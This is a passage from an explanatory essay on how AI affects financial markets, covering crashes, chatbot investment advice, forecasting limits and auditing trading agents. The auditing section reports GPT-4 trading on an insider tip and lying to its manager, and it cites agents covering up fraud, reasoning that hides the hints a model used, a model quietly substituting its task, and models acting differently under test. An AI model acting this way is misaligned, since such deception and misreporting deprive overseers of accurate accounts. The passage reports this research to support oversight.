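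The essay was only part of the reason for Monday's fall. On Saturday Trump had raised a new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15%, and CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) lists that first among the reasons. Investors had also been selling shares in software companies for weeks because of new AI tools. The best evidence for the essay's influence is that it had named payments, software and private credit companies as especially exposed, and all three groups dropped on Monday (Newsquawk, 2026). However, a separate announcement by Anthropic triggered IBM's sharp fall.

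The role of automated trading is even less clear here than in 2013. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 opened almost flat and briefly rose before it fell. Futures trade from Sunday evening, so a program that sold as soon as it had processed the essay would have done so before Monday morning. Futures did fall overnight but partly recovered before the opening. This timing fits investors who read the essay, talked about it and gradually lost confidence, though programs that follow prices may well have added to the selling.

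The essay made no false claim about the present, so nobody could correct it as AP had corrected its tweet. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal instead. RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack* reports the rebuttal's main evidence, including an 11% rise in job advertisements for software engineers over the year. An argument like this can persuade some investors, but it cannot end a market fall within minutes.

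### What chatbots tell households to buy

A household that asks a chatbot for advice may never see the headlines, but they can still influence the answer. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily share recommendations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, starting in August 2025. Some prompts asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over a year, and others asked the model to keep managing a portfolio it already had.

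The summary *AI managed household portfolios* reports that, on average, 40.9% of the money in the portfolios went into semiconductor companies. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 shares and put 18–20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia alone, while Gemini typically picked only four or five shares. The recommended companies had received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average listed firm. When the market moved by 1%, the portfolios typically moved by 1.6%.

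Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention is the main driver of the recommendations. But the recommended companies were also about 15 times as large as the average firm, and large companies are often in the news, so the effects of attention and size are hard to separate. A preference for either would steer many households towards the same few shares.

The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7 percentage points over six months. Most of that advantage came from the type of shares they held. Compared with shares of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage was only 0.6 points, which could easily be luck.

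Suppose 100,000 households each invest $10,000 on such advice. About $410 million of their combined $1 billion goes into chip companies. If those shares fall by 30%, every household loses more than $1,200 on them at the same time, even though none knew what the others were buying. Dividing the money among different chatbots' recommendations would help little, because all of them favoured large technology companies. This is consistent with the finding that six models interpreted headlines differently, since models can differ on news and still recommend the same famous companies.

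Whether the households also push up prices depends on timing. If they ask on different days over a year, their orders arrive gradually, and Nvidia is traded heavily enough to absorb them. If they all ask after the same headline, their orders arrive together, which is herding. The models also favoured shares that had recently risen, so a household that keeps following their advice acts as a positive-feedback investor, the kind the planning programs in the last section learned to exploit. An index fund also holds a lot of Nvidia, but it doesn't have to buy more when the price goes up.

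The result depends a good deal on the question. A request for shares that will beat the market is a request for a risky bet. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that when people ask AI for general financial advice, the answer is to save more, diversify and take less risk as they age. Models newer than those in the NBER study may also give different results.

Mood can also enter the advice through images. In an experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), language models chose between a safe and a risky investment after seeing an unrelated picture. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' stated estimates of the odds hardly changed. A user who checked only the chatbot's facts would not notice the problem.

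### Trading when ChatGPT is down

The NBER study measured what chatbots recommend, but not whether people follow the recommendations. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) looked for an effect on real trading by studying 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during US market hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

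Small investors made 6.3% fewer trades during the outages, so some of them evidently relied on ChatGPT. Share prices also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% in normal periods. Volatility was 9% lower, and small investors were more likely to buy shares that had fallen overnight and sell those that had risen. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and crowds out bargain hunters, which would raise the loop gain.

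This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can align the trades of many people, but it has gaps. If ChatGPT pushed most small investors to the same side, the imbalance between their purchases and sales should have shrunk during outages, but it did not measurably shrink. The part of volatility that affects the whole market fell by 27.5%, which seems a lot for a 6% drop in small investors' trades. Professionals use ChatGPT too, so some of the effect may have come from them. The study had no records of what people asked or which accounts used the chatbot, and it covered only 21 outages.

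### Apps that earn money when customers trade

A trading app may earn more when a user buys Nvidia shares, while ChatGPT's owner normally does not. This makes apps and online advisers the most direct route from an algorithm to the public. Many US brokers charge no commission, but market makers pay them for customers' orders, so they earn more when customers trade often, whether or not those customers get the returns they want.

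Software can worsen this conflict of interest even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an app uses reinforcement learning to choose which alerts to send and counts each trade as a reward. If frightening alerts make one customer trade and exciting ones work on another, the program will learn to send each customer the kind that leads to trades. The alerts can all be true, because on most days some share has risen sharply and another has fallen.

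In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology in their dealings with investors, including through app design and alerts. Firms would have had to look for conflicts of interest in the technology and eliminate or neutralise, not just disclose, any that put their own interests ahead of investors'. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet, and that firms might stop offering useful tools.

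The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. US brokers must still act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but an alert or a list of popular shares may not count as a recommendation. Even the proposed rule would have covered only brokers and advisers, not general chatbots.

There is good evidence that app design changes how people trade. In a randomised experiment that the Ontario Securities Commission published in 2022, people using a simulated trading app made 39% more trades when they received points for trading, although the points were worth practically nothing. Showing people a list of the most traded shares increased trading in those shares by 14%.

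Real customers seem to react similarly. Brad Barber and colleagues (2022) studied the app Robinhood, which showed its users a short list of the day's biggest price moves. The users' buying was unusually concentrated in these attention-grabbing shares, and the shares they bought most heavily did about 4.7% worse than comparable ones over the next 20 trading days. Neither study involved an AI that adapts to each customer. A program that learns from every customer's reactions could presumably influence customers more than these fixed designs did.

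### Fabricated evidence that a bank is failing

False news can do more lasting damage to a bank than to a share price. Once AP denied the false report in 2013, there was no reason for the Dow to stay down. But if enough depositors believe that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, the bank may fail, and a denial then comes too late.

Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that in 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with the false news that Napoleon was dead. Prices in London rose until the hoax collapsed, and a court convicted several people of conspiracy. Danielsson argues that a convincing deepfake of a failing bank could now move prices worldwide within seconds. The deepfake would be most dangerous when markets were already under stress, and an attacker can wait for such a moment or help create one.

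The closest thing to an experimental test of this argument is a 2025 study by the British research firm Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. They showed UK bank customers AI-generated posts suggesting that their money was unsafe. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. The firms estimated that spending £10 to spread such posts could move as much as £1 million, based on these answers, online ad prices and typical deposit sizes.

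That estimate is probably far too high. People can say they would move their money without having to do it, whereas a real customer can check the news, call the bank or remember that deposit insurance covers the balance. The damage also depends on how many customers the posts reach. The bank in the earlier example held 15 in cash for every 100 of deposits. If fake posts reached customers with 5% of the deposits and 60% of those customers left, the bank would lose 3 of every 100 and survive. The posts would bring it down only if they started a loop in which news of the first withdrawals frightened the other customers into leaving. AI agents that move deposits automatically would speed up that loop if they treated the fake posts as real.

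### Which of these is manipulation

"Manipulating the public" can mean deceiving people, exploiting those who follow trends, or influencing people through accurate prices. All three can cost savers the same amount, but some fit the term better than others.

Deception is the clearest case of manipulation. The hackers of 2013 created an artificial price by misleading investors. A trader who bets against a bank's shares and then uses AI to fake its collapse would be doing what the rumour-mongers of 1814 did. The tariff report of 2025 also misled people, but nobody has shown that anyone made it up. If it was an honest misreading, it was not manipulation, even though it moved the market.

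A trader who pushes up a price to attract buyers who follow rising prices is manipulating the market, because the price is then a false signal of demand. Selling to such buyers is not manipulation in itself, and if the rise began without the seller, the sale even helps to end the bubble. As with the learning program's false orders, the test is whether the trader's first purchases would have made sense if nobody had reacted.

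Influencing people through true prices is not manipulation, since a headline about a genuine sale is accurate even if it frightens thousands of savers. Citrini's essay is close to this category because it labelled its fiction as such.

A trading app that selectively shows customers accurate prices to get them to trade is the hardest case to classify. It manipulates them in the everyday sense, because it uses their excitement or fear for its own profit. But their orders are genuine, so the law on market manipulation does not fit, and rules on conflicts of interest are more suitable. Those rules would not cover a chatbot that recommends Nvidia to everyone merely because Nvidia is always in the news. The chatbot's owner earns nothing from the trades and nobody receives a false signal, so this is not manipulation in any useful sense, even if it eventually moves more of the public's money than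 all the hoaxes combined.

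## What can and cannot be predicted

Some of what AI investors do is easy to forecast. A chatbot asked in late 2025 for shares that would beat the market was very likely to recommend chip companies. But nobody could use this to predict the day its users would all want to sell, or what the next version would recommend. The fifth premise, that nobody can predict the outcome, combines three claims: nobody can predict when a crash will come, what a particular AI system will do, or which conditions make a market fragile. The evidence is strong for the claim about timing, mixed for the claim about AI systems, and weak for the claim about fragility.

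### When a crash will come

If everybody believes a public forecast of the date of a future crash, the forecast will be wrong, because people will act on it before that date. Suppose a trusted institute announces on Monday that share prices will fall by 20% on Friday. Anyone who believes this will want to sell by Thursday. But if everybody sells on Thursday, prices fall on Thursday, so it is better to sell on Wednesday, and so on back to Monday. Prices therefore fall on Monday, or perhaps not at all if the announcement prompts banks and regulators to act.

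The argument doesn't apply to a forecaster who keeps the date secret and trades too little to move the price. It also doesn't rule out conditional forecasts, such as "if prices fall by 5%, these funds will have to sell." Grunberg and Modigliani point out that a forecaster can sometimes find a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. This is possible for a default rate but not for the date of a crash, because people react by selling earlier.

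Timing is also hard to predict because some situations have several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. In the middle range of the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, everybody staying was an equilibrium, and so was everybody redeeming. Which one happens depends on what the investors expect of one another, so a rumour with no bearing on the fund's assets could decide it. Even an observer who knows every rule and payoff therefore can't predict the outcome.

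Experts on past crises have not been much better at predicting when the next one will come. Randall Kroszner, a former Federal Reserve governor, told British MPs in July that he and Ben Bernanke had both studied the 1930s closely, but that he did not think they had expected to face a similar crisis (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He added that having studied the period was very helpful once the crisis came.

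Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI won't make crises predictable. Every crisis differs in its details, and its course depends on how the authorities respond. Officials like to keep their intentions vague, and often don't know what they would do. These responses are not in any dataset, so a neural network cannot learn them. Their argument is probably too pessimistic about newer models, which can reason about an official's incentives much as a human expert does. But if such a model forecast the date of a crisis and everyone believed it, people would still sell before then.

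### What a learning program will do

Programs that learn from one another can be unpredictable even if they follow simple, known rules. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who repeat the same game. Each has many possible moves, typically 50, and a computer draws the payoffs for every pair of moves at random. For each move, a player keeps a score:

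new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff of the move against the opponent's current mix of moves

The player then picks each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). Here α is how quickly the player forgets, and β is how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. Chance plays no part in the learning, because the players respond to average results. Galla and Farmer found three kinds of behaviour:

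| Players | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Forget quickly, or respond weakly to scores | They settle on one stable pattern |
| Remember for a long time, with similar interests | They settle on one of a huge number of stable patterns |
| Remember for a long time, with opposed interests | They often never settle, and their behaviour can be chaotic |

Rock-paper-scissors helps show why. If one player often plays rock, the other starts to play more paper. The first player responds with more scissors, and the second switches to rock. In a game with 50 possible moves and random payoffs, many such cycles overlap, and the combined pattern may never repeat.

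In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. Suppose an error grows tenfold every 20 rounds. A forecaster who knows the starting scores to within 0.001 and can tolerate an error of 0.1 can look 40 rounds ahead. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only 20 rounds. Galla and Farmer's chaotic games often involved so many independent changes that the play was effectively random. Total payoffs still showed a recognisable pattern of quiet periods and sudden bursts, as financial markets do. A forecaster might therefore learn how often bursts occur without knowing when the next one will come.

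James Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the model to more players and found that the range of conditions in which play settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Farmer (2019) tested six learning methods on random games. They could predict when the methods would fail to settle by checking the payoff table for cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. So an analyst who knows a game's payoffs can sometimes tell in advance that play will be unpredictable.

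Trading meets several conditions for chaos. It has many players and many possible orders, and short-term profits often come at other traders' expense. But its payoffs are not random, because a share that is far too cheap is usually worth buying whatever the others do. The learning traders in published simulations, including Dou and colleagues' speculators and the Q-learners in the fund experiment, have mostly reached stable behavior. Both studies reduced random exploration over time, which makes stability easier to reach. A firm can also stop a program's learning before letting it trade. Nobody has demonstrated this kind of chaos among learning programs on a real exchange.

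LLM agents are hard to predict for other reasons. In the fund experiment, identical copies with identical instructions made different choices. An agent may also break the law despite being told to obey it. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model traded on inside information it received, then lied to its overseers.

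Testing an AI trading system is a better guide to its behavior than reading its instructions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had employees in six offices each bring in a book to give away and send an AI agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. The researchers then re-ran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did. Trading shares is very different from swapping free books, but the same method would work for both. Repeated runs can show how often an agent does something, even when nobody can predict what it will do next.

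Such results may stop being valid when a firm changes its model, and models change quickly. In the June speech in Sintra, Breeden said that the length of software tasks the latest AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. The advances of spring 2026 had still surprised officials.

### How a calm market could turn suddenly

Danielsson and Uthemann mainly discuss the conditions for a crisis, not its date. In their model, each investor, human or AI, chooses once between running (selling or withdrawing money) and staying. The strength of the financial system, θ, is the share of investors it can lose before a crisis begins. Running earns nothing, while staying costs c in either case and earns b if there is no crisis. Each investor has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ.

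Those small errors remove the problem of several equilibria. An investor on the borderline has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that fewer than θ will run is then θ itself, so staying is worthwhile if bθ is greater than c. A crisis happens whenever θ is below

θ* = c / b

If staying costs 2 and brings in 5, the threshold is 0.4, so a system that can survive losing at most 35% of its investors has a crisis, but one that can survive losing 45% does not.

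In this model, AI can change the outcome through better information, greater speed and shared information. Better information means smaller errors in the private estimates. If the errors are spread evenly, the model gives these shares of investors who run:

| Strength θ | Estimates off by up to 0.1 | Estimates off by up to 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 15% | 0% |
| 0.41 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 45% | 90% |
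| 0.35 | 65% | 100% |

The crisis begins at the same threshold whether estimates are rough or precise, so better information makes it much more abrupt but not more likely. With rough estimates, an official watching withdrawals would see them rise from 15% to 35% before the threshold. With precise estimates, nobody withdraws until almost everybody does, so the official would lose this early warning.

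Speed raises the threshold itself. If a share μ of the investors are AI systems, which always get out when they try, and people succeed only with probability p, then

θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is still 0.4 and people get out half the time. The threshold is 0.20 without AI, 0.25 when a quarter of investors are AI, and 0.30 when half are, so some systems that were strong enough before are now at risk. But if people already get out 90% of the time, the threshold can only rise from 0.36 to 0.40. AI would matter less in a market that was already very fast.

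Public information can bring back several equilibria when it is precise enough compared with private information, according to an earlier result that Danielsson and Uthemann draw on. If all investors see the same alarming signal, each can expect the others to act on it. AI systems trained on similar data may give such signals more weight. But if AI also makes private estimates more precise, as in the table, it works against this effect. Finding out which effect is stronger would take data, which the model does not include.

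The conclusions also assume that all investors know the payoffs and act rationally, that AI and people want the same things, and that everybody decides only once. The basic model has no market price, so bargain hunters cannot appear when assets become cheap, and it has no central bank to intervene. It also does not include the passage of time, so "abrupt" means that a small drop in strength causes a large increase in running. Danielsson and Uthemann also claim that a crisis that once took days could unfold in minutes, but they base this on the speed of AI systems, not on the model.

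### An alarm before the flash crash

If markets become fragile before they crash, some measure of trading might give a warning. The best-known candidate is VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara introduced it in 2011 in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*. They reasoned that one-sided trading endangers market makers, because the traders behind it may know something the market makers don't. Market makers who lose too much to such traders withdraw, and liquidity disappears.

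The calculation divides trading into buckets of equal volume V, each a fiftieth of an average day's trading. It estimates how much of each bucket was buying and how much was selling, and averages the difference over the last 50 buckets:

VPIN = sum of |buying − selling| / (50 × V)

If every bucket contains 70% buying and 30% selling, VPIN is 0.4. Buying and selling are difficult to tell apart because every trade has both a buyer and a seller. Easley and colleagues estimated the split from prices by grouping trades into short intervals, usually one minute, and dividing the price change in each by its typical size. If the price did not change, they counted 50% of the interval's trading as buying, and if it rose by the typical size, they counted 84%.

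By their account, VPIN was in the highest 10% of its past values by 11:55 a.m. on 6 May 2010, more than two and a half hours before the crash. It entered the highest 5% by 1:08 p.m. and reached a record by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the mutual fund's program began to sell.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, disputed almost all of this. They found that the measure peaked after the crash, not before it, and predicted short-term volatility poorly. Its limited predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link to the pace of trading.

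Heavy trading can sharply raise VPIN even when the price moves no more than usual each minute. On an ordinary day, a bucket takes about eight minutes to fill. If the price alternately rises and falls by its typical amount each minute, the estimated buying and selling cancel out, and the bucket's imbalance is zero. If trading is so heavy that a single minute fills the bucket, nothing cancels, and the imbalance is 68%. A simple count of trades would also have shown that trading was heavy.

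In a later study (2015), Andersen and Bondarenko used exchange data that identified buying and selling almost perfectly. VPIN calculated from these data behaved in the opposite way to the original version. The original also did not improve volatility forecasts that already accounted for trading volume and recent volatility.

Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had not tested the measure as they defined it. They also argue that knowing who started a trade no longer reveals who is informed, since well-informed traders often place an order and wait for someone else to trade against it. This argument is a reasonable defence of estimating the split from prices, but it doesn't rebut the finding that forecasts based on volume and volatility alone are just as good.

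Even without these problems, a high VPIN reading before a single crash would be weak evidence that VPIN can predict crashes. With 50 buckets a day and 250 trading days, about 625 buckets a year would have readings in the highest 5% on average, while crashes like that of 2010 are years apart. Jung Heon Song, Kesheng Wu and Horst Simon (2014) reported that better settings could cut VPIN's false-alarm rate across many futures contracts from 7% to 2%. But they were looking for bursts of volatility, which are much more common than crashes, and chose the settings by searching past data. A test of early warning would need to fix the settings and the alarm level in advance, then count both the crashes VPIN catches and its false alarms. VPIN has not passed such a test.

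### What central banks are simulating

Central banks have begun to study AI traders in simulations, where they can run the same crisis repeatedly. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen and called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank rejected the criticism in a letter that MPs published on 16 April (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

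The letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) describes two separate projects. One uses scenario analysis to examine how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and the main financial markets. The other uses simulations to find out when AI traders would herd and make a crisis worse. This second project could also explore how to write agents' goals to take account of the public interest. The letter contains no results from either project.

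In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market for comparing portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones that are LLM agents. The researchers want to see how the agents interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time. The project's poster adds that they will look for the causes of similar behaviour, examine whether it amplifies stress, and test ways of changing it.

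This design could help with the question that Danielsson and Uthemann's model leaves open, because it can measure how similar the agents' decisions are. The comparison with fixed rules also matters, because fixed rules can produce herding too. But the project was still under way in late November, according to Business Quarter, and has no published results. The closest available findings come from the fund experiment.

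There are already results for single agents. *From prompts to payments* describes a simulated agent that managed a bank's cash for payments. It completed tasks with several steps and referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to people. This is useful evidence about one agent, but it cannot show what happens when many banks use the same one.

The Bank of England may also include AI in its next system-wide exercise, which asks many firms at once how they would respond to an imaginary shock. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI was one option in October, but officials had not made a decision. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a faster version in which a regulator's AI queries firms' AI systems about how they would respond, sends them the combined result, and queries them again. The repeated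 queries would capture some of the feedback that a single round misses.

All such tests depend on agents behaving the same way in a real crisis as they do in the test. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Breeden, speaking in Sintra, mentioned evidence that some models behave differently when tested. Goldstein's argument that learning traders cannot tell a simulation from a real market applies to simple Q-learners, but it may not hold for LLM agents.

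### Measuring fragility without a date

Officials can already measure some of the conditions that make a market fragile. The Bank of England's November report notes that hedge funds in government bond markets borrow heavily and often follow similar strategies. Information from market participants suggests that selling by such funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The Financial Policy Committee had identified weaknesses in these markets beforehand but had not predicted that France would be affected, or when. The effects on other markets were limited, so even a correctly identified weakness may not lead to disaster.

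Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, made a similar distinction before the Treasury Committee in July. He said the conflict in the Middle East had not directly increased the structural problems the Bank had identified, but had raised the risk of their "crystallising". Regulators can measure leverage and similar holdings because they build up over months, but a trigger such as a war can come from outside finance.

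For AI, regulators would also need to know how much money agents control, how many accounts share an automatic selling rule, and how similarly the agents respond to the same news. They could not use low volatility as a substitute for this information. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce everyday volatility while making extreme events worse, and in Kohli's simulation volatility barely changed even as the worst falls grew.

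Even with good data, estimates of how far prices will fall become less precise as a market becomes more fragile. Suppose regulators can measure the loop gain to within 0.05. If their estimate is 0.5, an initial fall of 1% would grow to between 1.8% and 2.2%. If it is 0.9, the same fall would grow to between 6.7% and 20%. They could confidently say that the second market was more dangerous and should have less leverage, but not how far its prices would fall.

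## What can and cannot be audited

A crash that nobody predicted may still be easy to explain afterwards if someone kept the records. The sixth premise is that nobody can explain a crash afterwards once AI is trading. An auditor can use order records to find out who traded what. To explain why one firm's model placed its orders, the auditor also needs the model and all the inputs it had received. To explain how the models of many firms together produced an outcome, the auditor needs all of those models.

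### Who traded what

An audit trail is a set of time-stamped records of orders and trades that investigators can use to reconstruct events. It has to include cancelled orders, because spoofers usually cancel their false orders.

In May 2010, US regulators had no audit trail that covered every stock exchange. The flash crash that month took minutes, but the CFTC and SEC published their joint account on 30 September, almost five months later. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how regulators previously relied on separate trails for shares and options, and on a request system that supplied customers' names only for completed trades. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error, partly because they often had no common identifier for the same order.

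In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for US shares and listed options. It was fully running by July 2024. Suppose a fund asks its broker to sell 1,000 shares. The broker sends an order for 600 to one exchange and an order for 400 to another, then cancels the second order. The broker and the exchanges report each step, and the CAT links the reports into one history. Staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA can search the CAT, but the public cannot.

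With the CAT, investigators could probably reconstruct the stock-market part of the flash crash much faster. But the fall began in E-mini futures, which the CAT does not cover, so they would still have to match records from two separate systems. Better records also might not establish the cause. Aldrich and colleagues had the full E-mini order book for that day and still called part of their explanation preliminary.

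The CAT's future is uncertain. The SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million, partly because the system received 154 trillion records in 2024, more than ten times the number planned. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the formula for sharing the cost. The new formula lets the CAT charge brokers only until March 2028, and an industry group is challenging it. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should pay for the system from its own budget. In April 2026, the SEC invited comments on whether to replace the CAT.

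The SEC has also reduced the customer data in the CAT to protect privacy. Since January 2026, the exchanges have not had to collect customers' names and addresses for it. Each customer still has a code, so investigators can follow one person's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the name, which slows the investigation.

European law focuses more on the algorithm. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms to mark orders that an algorithm generated and identify the algorithm. High-frequency traders must keep records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. All firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs before using them.

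These marks miss much of the AI that firms used in 2026. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that software which only informs a trader of an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. If a language model recommends a sale and a trader types in the order, the records show an ordinary human decision, even if a hundred traders follow the same model's advice in the same minute.

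### Replaying a model's decision

A simple Q-learner is fairly easy to audit. The firm needs to keep the table of values, the situation the program saw, and the random seed, which is the starting number a computer uses to generate its random choices. Running the program again with these records produces the same order. The firm must save the table as it was when the program chose the order, because the program changes it after every step.

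An LLM agent also looks things up and uses other software, so an audit needs more records. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) lists the model version, instructions, settings, every request the agent made and every answer it received. An auditor can then replay the case with the saved answers, so that new market data don't affect the result. But the agent may make a different request during the replay, for which there is no saved answer. Even using the same random seed does not guarantee that a model hosted by another company will produce the same output. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports fully repeatable output in some financial tasks, but larger models were less consistent.

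A replay can also reach the same decision in a different way. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a hundred invented cases, such as suspicious payments and faulty data, and ran each case three times. The score is the share of the three runs that gave the most common result, averaged over the cases with complete records:

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
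| --- | --- | --- |
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools used | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The figures in the bottom row are low, since three completely different runs would still score 33%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always passed the problem to a person. But in one run it searched for earlier cases and found none, while in the other two it found a record of 50. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

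Khatchadourian also deleted steps from the records of 48 runs by two smaller models. The records still matched each other perfectly, because the same steps were missing from each. Comparing them with a separate log, written as each tool finished, exposed every deletion. A firm should therefore not rely only on the log that its agent software produces.

### What explanation methods show

Even a perfect replay shows only that the model would place the same order again. Explanation methods try to measure how much each input contributed to that order. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory.

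Suppose a program sells nothing on a quiet day. It sells 100 shares if only the price falls, none if there is only bad news, and 300 if both happen. Adding the price fall first raises sales by 100 shares, and adding it after the news raises them by 300. The method attributes the average, 200 shares, to the price fall and the remaining 100 to the news.

This method helps auditors find out what a program responds to. But if the firm's own earlier sales had caused the price to fall, the method would still attribute 200 shares to "the price fall". It doesn't show how the program's orders affect its later inputs. To see the whole feedback loop, an auditor also has to account for the price impact of the firm's trades.

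Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a language model as it works. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that patterns in these numbers shifted before an agent's portfolio reached its lowest point. Such a shift might be a warning, but an auditor can't tell from it why the agent bought a particular share.

### Whether an agent's written reasons are evidence

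LLM agents can explain themselves in plain language, which seems to make them easier to audit than other programs, but their explanations may be unreliable. The best-known warning of this is the insider-trading experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann cite. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran it in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4.

GPT-4 played a trader at an invented company that was under pressure to improve its results. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and it then received a tip about an unannounced merger. In most runs it bought the shares anyway, then usually told its manager that it had acted on something else, such as market trends. Its private notes, which the manager could not see, often mentioned the tip and the need to hide it.

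The report to the manager was false, but the private notes were good evidence of misconduct. An auditor might not have needed either, because the message with the tip arrived just before the purchase. GPT-4 is long out of date, and Apollo designed the situation to tempt it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in 2026. However, *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes simulations in which newer agents covered up fraud to protect a company.

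Private notes can be misleading too. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier test in which researchers gave reasoning models hints about the answer to a question. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on the reasoning steps they write down, by removing one step at a time. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks, so the value of written reasoning depends heavily on the model. A step may be unnecessary because another step repeats it. The tests did not involve trading.

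An auditor also needs the original instruction. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude model wrote reasoning that looked responsible but quietly replaced its assigned task with another. Nobody could have noticed the change from the reasoning alone.

An agent's stated reasons for a trade may be true, but they need checking. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends linking each explanation to the order number and to a saved copy of the market data. If an agent writes that it sold because the gap between buying and selling prices was wide, an auditor can check the gap in the saved data. This can expose a false statement, but it cannot show that a true one was the real reason. For example, market trends may well have favoured the shares that GPT-4 bought, but that would not show that it bought them because of those trends.

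An auditor can test the real reason for a trade by changing one input and running the case many times. If an agent buys in 80 of 100 runs with a tip and in 5 of 100 without it, the tip affected the decision, whatever reason the agent gave. The test requires access to the version of the model that made the trade, so a firm that rents its model should make sure the supplier keeps old versions.

### What regulators expect firms to keep

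Barr (2025) said in a November speech, *AI and Central Banking*, that financial decisions based on AI must be explainable and replicable, and that developers still struggled with both. Regulators in Europe and the US have since addressed this in different ways.

ESMA's February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading is non-binding. The EU's trading rules do not specifically mention AI, but they already require a firm's compliance staff to understand in general how its algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This applies even if the firm bought the algorithm from someone else.

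The same rules require firms to record and approve every material change to an algorithm, and to retest the algorithm afterwards. ESMA says it would be good practice to retest after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns about small adjustments that add up. A program that sells after a 5% fall might lower that threshold by 0.02 percentage points a day. No single change would seem worth a test, but after 100 days the program would sell after a 3% fall. Firms must also review their algorithms every year, which might catch the drift, but late.

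US bank regulators have for now excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April to replace guidance from 2011, recommends that banks test their models, compare predictions with outcomes, and keep an inventory and documentation. These recommendations are not enforceable. The guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an LLM agent that reviews the same loans. Banks are still supposed to control such agents through their general risk management.

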